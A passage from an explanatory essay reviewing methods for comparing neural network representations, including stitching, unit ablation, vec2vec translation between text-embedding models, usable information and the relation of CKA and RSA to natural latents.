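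The repair depends on using the receiver's responses as the target. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained the stitch on the true labels instead, the pixel network again looked compatible. They had no independent measure of how similar the networks were, so they judged the method by whether its results made sense. The synthetic images also need not resemble any photograph, so the method may penalise two networks for responding differently to inputs that neither will ever receive. The method is still a substantial improvement, because it can detect a difference in cues that accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal.

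### Removing units

A network may contain information that its later layers never use. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) measured use separately by *ablating* groups of units (removing their contribution). They recorded how much each ablation changed the network's performance and what a linear decoder could read from the representation. They then checked which of these two changes the similarity measures tracked.

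Every measure tested was more sensitive to changes in decodable information than to changes in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than CCA-based measures, but their advantage shrank when the comparison was with performance. This fits Harvey and colleagues' derivation of CKA as agreement between decoders.

Ablation shows that a network depends on a group of units, but not which information in them matters. Like stitching, it can also produce activations that the later layers have never received, which may account for part of a drop in performance. Even so, a convergence claim based on CKA is more about what an outside decoder could extract from two networks than about what either network does with that information.

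### Translation without paired examples

Stitches trained on labels learn from those labels where each cluster should go. Jha and colleagues trained *vec2vec* without this information. The method translates between text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They gave it a million vectors from each of two models, and the two sets came from entirely different passages, so it never had two vectors for the same text.

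The translator maps both models' vectors into a common space and from there into either model's own space. During training, it has to meet four requirements:

- Another network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from genuine vectors.
- A vector sent into the common space and straight back should not change.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
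- Translation should preserve the dot products between pairs of vectors.

Jha and colleagues tested the translation by translating the vector for a new passage and finding the nearest genuine vector among those for 8,192 passages. The nearest vector belonged to the correct passage in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time.

Six of the 20 translations add little to this evidence because they are between three models built on the same base network, BERT, and searching with the untranslated vectors already found the right passage at least 99% of the time. In the other 14, searching with the untranslated vectors almost never found the right passage, but searching with vec2vec's translations found it 82% to 100% of the time.

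Identification accuracy gives a lower bound on how much information survives. Identifying one of 8,192 equally likely passages takes 13 bits, and by Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, an accuracy of 82% implies that at least 10 of those bits survive. By contrast, the neighbour overlap between vision and language models in 2024 was so low that two systems sharing only 3.8 bits about broad categories could match it.

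A translated vector can have high cosine similarity to the correct vector and still be matched to the wrong passage. Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with matching methods that had the complete list of correct target vectors and only needed to pair them up. When translating from the GTR model to the E5 model, vec2vec and the best matching method both had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, but vec2vec found the right passage 84% of the time and the matching method almost never did.

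Jha and colleagues trained the translators on search queries and answers from Wikipedia, and accuracy fell on unfamiliar text. From GTR to E5, it fell from 84% on text like the training data to 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. The translations stayed about as close to their targets, with average cosine similarities of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.82, but many other medical records were probably just as close. Translation between some models was more accurate, and from Granite to GTR it was still right for 60% of medical records.

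Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced it with a simpler method that learns a linear map close to a rotation. It groups each model's vectors into clusters and compares the cluster centres within each model. If *Sᴬ* and *Sᴮ* hold these similarities for models A and B, the method looks for the pairing *π* of clusters that maximises

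$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

The method then uses the paired clusters as reference points to guess which vectors correspond, fits a rotation to those guesses, and repeatedly improves both. Dar reports that it matches or exceeds vec2vec's performance with 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million, on an ordinary processor. A flexible translator could in principle succeed despite large differences in geometry, so this method's success with a nearly rigid map is better evidence that the models arrange texts alike.

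Successful translation without paired inputs is stronger evidence of common structure than a similarity score because the method does not use information about which inputs correspond. CKA and mutual *k*-NN take the correct pairing as given and measure how well the two spaces match under it, whereas vec2vec must infer the pairing from the shape of each space. Ten equally spaced clusters could match ten others in 3,628,800 ways, and without labels there would be no way to identify the right one. Random clusters like those that Smith and colleagues stitched into a classifier would therefore fail this test.

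However, this evidence covers only text-embedding models, which learn to place passages with similar meanings close together, so similar geometry is part of what their designers train for. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of input. Their results are therefore little evidence on whether a vision model and a language model converge. The vectors are also final outputs, so no later layers use them. Jha and colleagues did show that tools built for one model can extract information about a document from another model's translated vectors. This is evidence that the translations preserve meaning, but not that the two models process it in the same way.

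### Usable information

Stitching, decoding and translation all depend on which maps the researcher allows. *Usable information* makes that choice explicit. Let *V* be a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about a target *Y* that remains after the best predictor in the family has used the representation *Z* is

$$H_V(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[z](y)\right],$$

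where *f*[*z*](*y*) is the probability that predictor *f* assigns to the right answer. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with the best guess that ignores *Z*:

$$I_V(Z\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid Z).$$

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information (MI) if *V*, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits, and the target is whether they differ. The MI between the representation and the target is 1 bit, but the usable information for a linear classifier is zero, because no weighted sum of the two bits does better than guessing. A network with one hidden layer could extract the whole bit.

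Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use this idea to connect stitching with similarity scores. They begin with ordinary MI. Two representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ of an input *X* match if neither adds information about the input once the other is known:

$$I(Z_2;X\mid Z_1)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Z_1;X\mid Z_2)=0.$$

Replacing *X* with a task's label *Y* gives the condition for a match on that task. A match on the input guarantees a match on every task that the input determines, and a match on a detailed task guarantees one on any coarser version of it. Neither guarantee holds in reverse, since two networks could both encode whether a photograph contains an animal while only one encodes the species.

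Without a limit on the predictors, the condition on *X* is no more useful than MI as a test of convergence. Any two deterministic networks that give every input a distinct vector satisfy it, even if one of them is untrained. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict the predictors. Let *h*₂ be the later layers that normally read *Z*₂, and let the allowed predictors be *h*₂ itself and *h*₂ preceded by a stitch *s*. The usable information that *Z*₂ adds is then

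$$I_V(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\left(0,\;\inf_s \text{CE}(h_2\circ s(Z_1))-\text{CE}(h_2(Z_2))\right),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise. If the original network has a loss of 0.20 nats and the best stitched one has 0.35, the gap is 0.15 nats. The stitching penalty, measured as a loss instead of an error rate, is thus an amount of usable information.

The equality follows almost directly from the choice of predictors. Every predictor in this family takes either *Z*₁ or *Z*₂ as input, never both, so it cannot use information that is available only from the two together. This is also a problem for Almudévar and Ortega's claim about ordinary MI that perfect stitching in both directions means neither representation adds information about the label to the other. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and each representation matches it 90% of the time, with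 independent errors. Each can replace the other with no increase in loss, but the two together provide about 0.21 bits more information about the label than either alone. The same could be true of two equally accurate classifiers that make mistakes on different photographs, so perfect stitching does not show that they share all their information about the task.

### CKA and RSA as proxies for usable information

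Almudévar and Ortega compare representations without a task by measuring how well a permitted map can reconstruct one from the other. If the errors are Gaussian and equal in size in every direction, the usable gap depends on the squared error, and the score is *R*², the share of variance explained. They take the lower of the two directions' scores, so a representation that contains another plus much else does not count as a match.

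The study tested these ideas on 58 image classifiers of 14 architectures, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. Among fully connected networks, it compared standard similarity measures with the *R*² of maps limited to approximate rotations and a single rescaling. The *R*² of these maps was strongly related to CKA (*R*² = 0.937 across comparisons) and RSA (0.912), and less strongly to SVCCA (0.650).

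Almudévar and Ortega describe CKA and RSA as estimators of usable information under restricted predictors, but they acknowledge that they observed this link empirically and did not prove it. The link can fail badly. In the earlier example, where two representations share one large feature and each have 99 small private ones, linear CKA is 0.99, but the best rotation and rescaling of one representation explains only (100/199)², or about 25%, of the variance in the other. The close relationship in their experiment therefore depends on the networks they compared, and a CKA score cannot be converted into bits.

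Almudévar and Ortega also tested how matching on a task relates to matching on the input. Stitching often succeeded in one direction and failed in the other. On CIFAR-100, they used the same networks to identify either 100 detailed classes or 20 broader groups. Layers almost always stitched at least as well for the broader groups. Almudévar and Ortega attribute the rare exceptions to imperfect training of the stitches.

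As the reconstruction score approached 1, the chance that a stitched network would keep at least 95% of the original accuracy approached 100%. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a related bound on the error after stitching in terms of the alignment between two models' kernels. But many layers with low reconstruction scores also stitched well, so a low score does not rule out shared information about a task. A good stitch on one task also does not show that the networks would match on another.

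*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies the same separation between function and representation mathematically, in deep linear networks. In these networks, the next layer can cancel any invertible linear change to a hidden layer, so the outputs can stay the same even if the distances between hidden vectors change greatly. A linear stitch could undo this change, but a rotation usually could not.

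Almudévar and Ortega compare only image classifiers trained with labels, and they never pair a convolutional network with a fully connected one. They include no transformers, so their comparisons do not test the models behind the 2024 claim. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that even a complete account of CKA and RSA in terms of decoding would concern what one can read out of a system, and that nobody intended these measures to show that two systems have the same internal mechanism.

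### How close these tests come to the conditions for a natural latent

The matching condition of Almudévar and Ortega resembles mediation, one of the two conditions for a natural latent, because both require two variables to be independent given a third. The two variables are the input and the other network's representation in the matching condition, but two parts of the world in mediation. If two networks both record only the brightness of a photograph's top-left pixel, their representations match perfectly. But that brightness does not explain what the left and right halves of the photograph have in common, so it fails mediation. It also fails redundancy, the other condition, because one cannot recover it from the right half.

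Stitching and translation come closer to testing the natural latent theorem's conclusion that one agent's latent determines another's. They also limit how complicated the function between the two latents may be, which the theorem does not. However, they test only particular pairs of networks, while the theorem covers every latent that mediates between the two parts of the world, including those no network has learned yet.

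To test the conditions themselves, researchers would need a candidate variable, such as the temperature of a simulated gas. They could check whether it meets both conditions for the two halves of the container, then look for it in two networks and use a simple map to transfer it between them. Suppose they replaced only the temperature signal in one network with a value from the other. If the receiving network's predictions changed as they would for a real change of temperature, that would be direct evidence that both networks encode the same abstraction and that the receiving network uses it.
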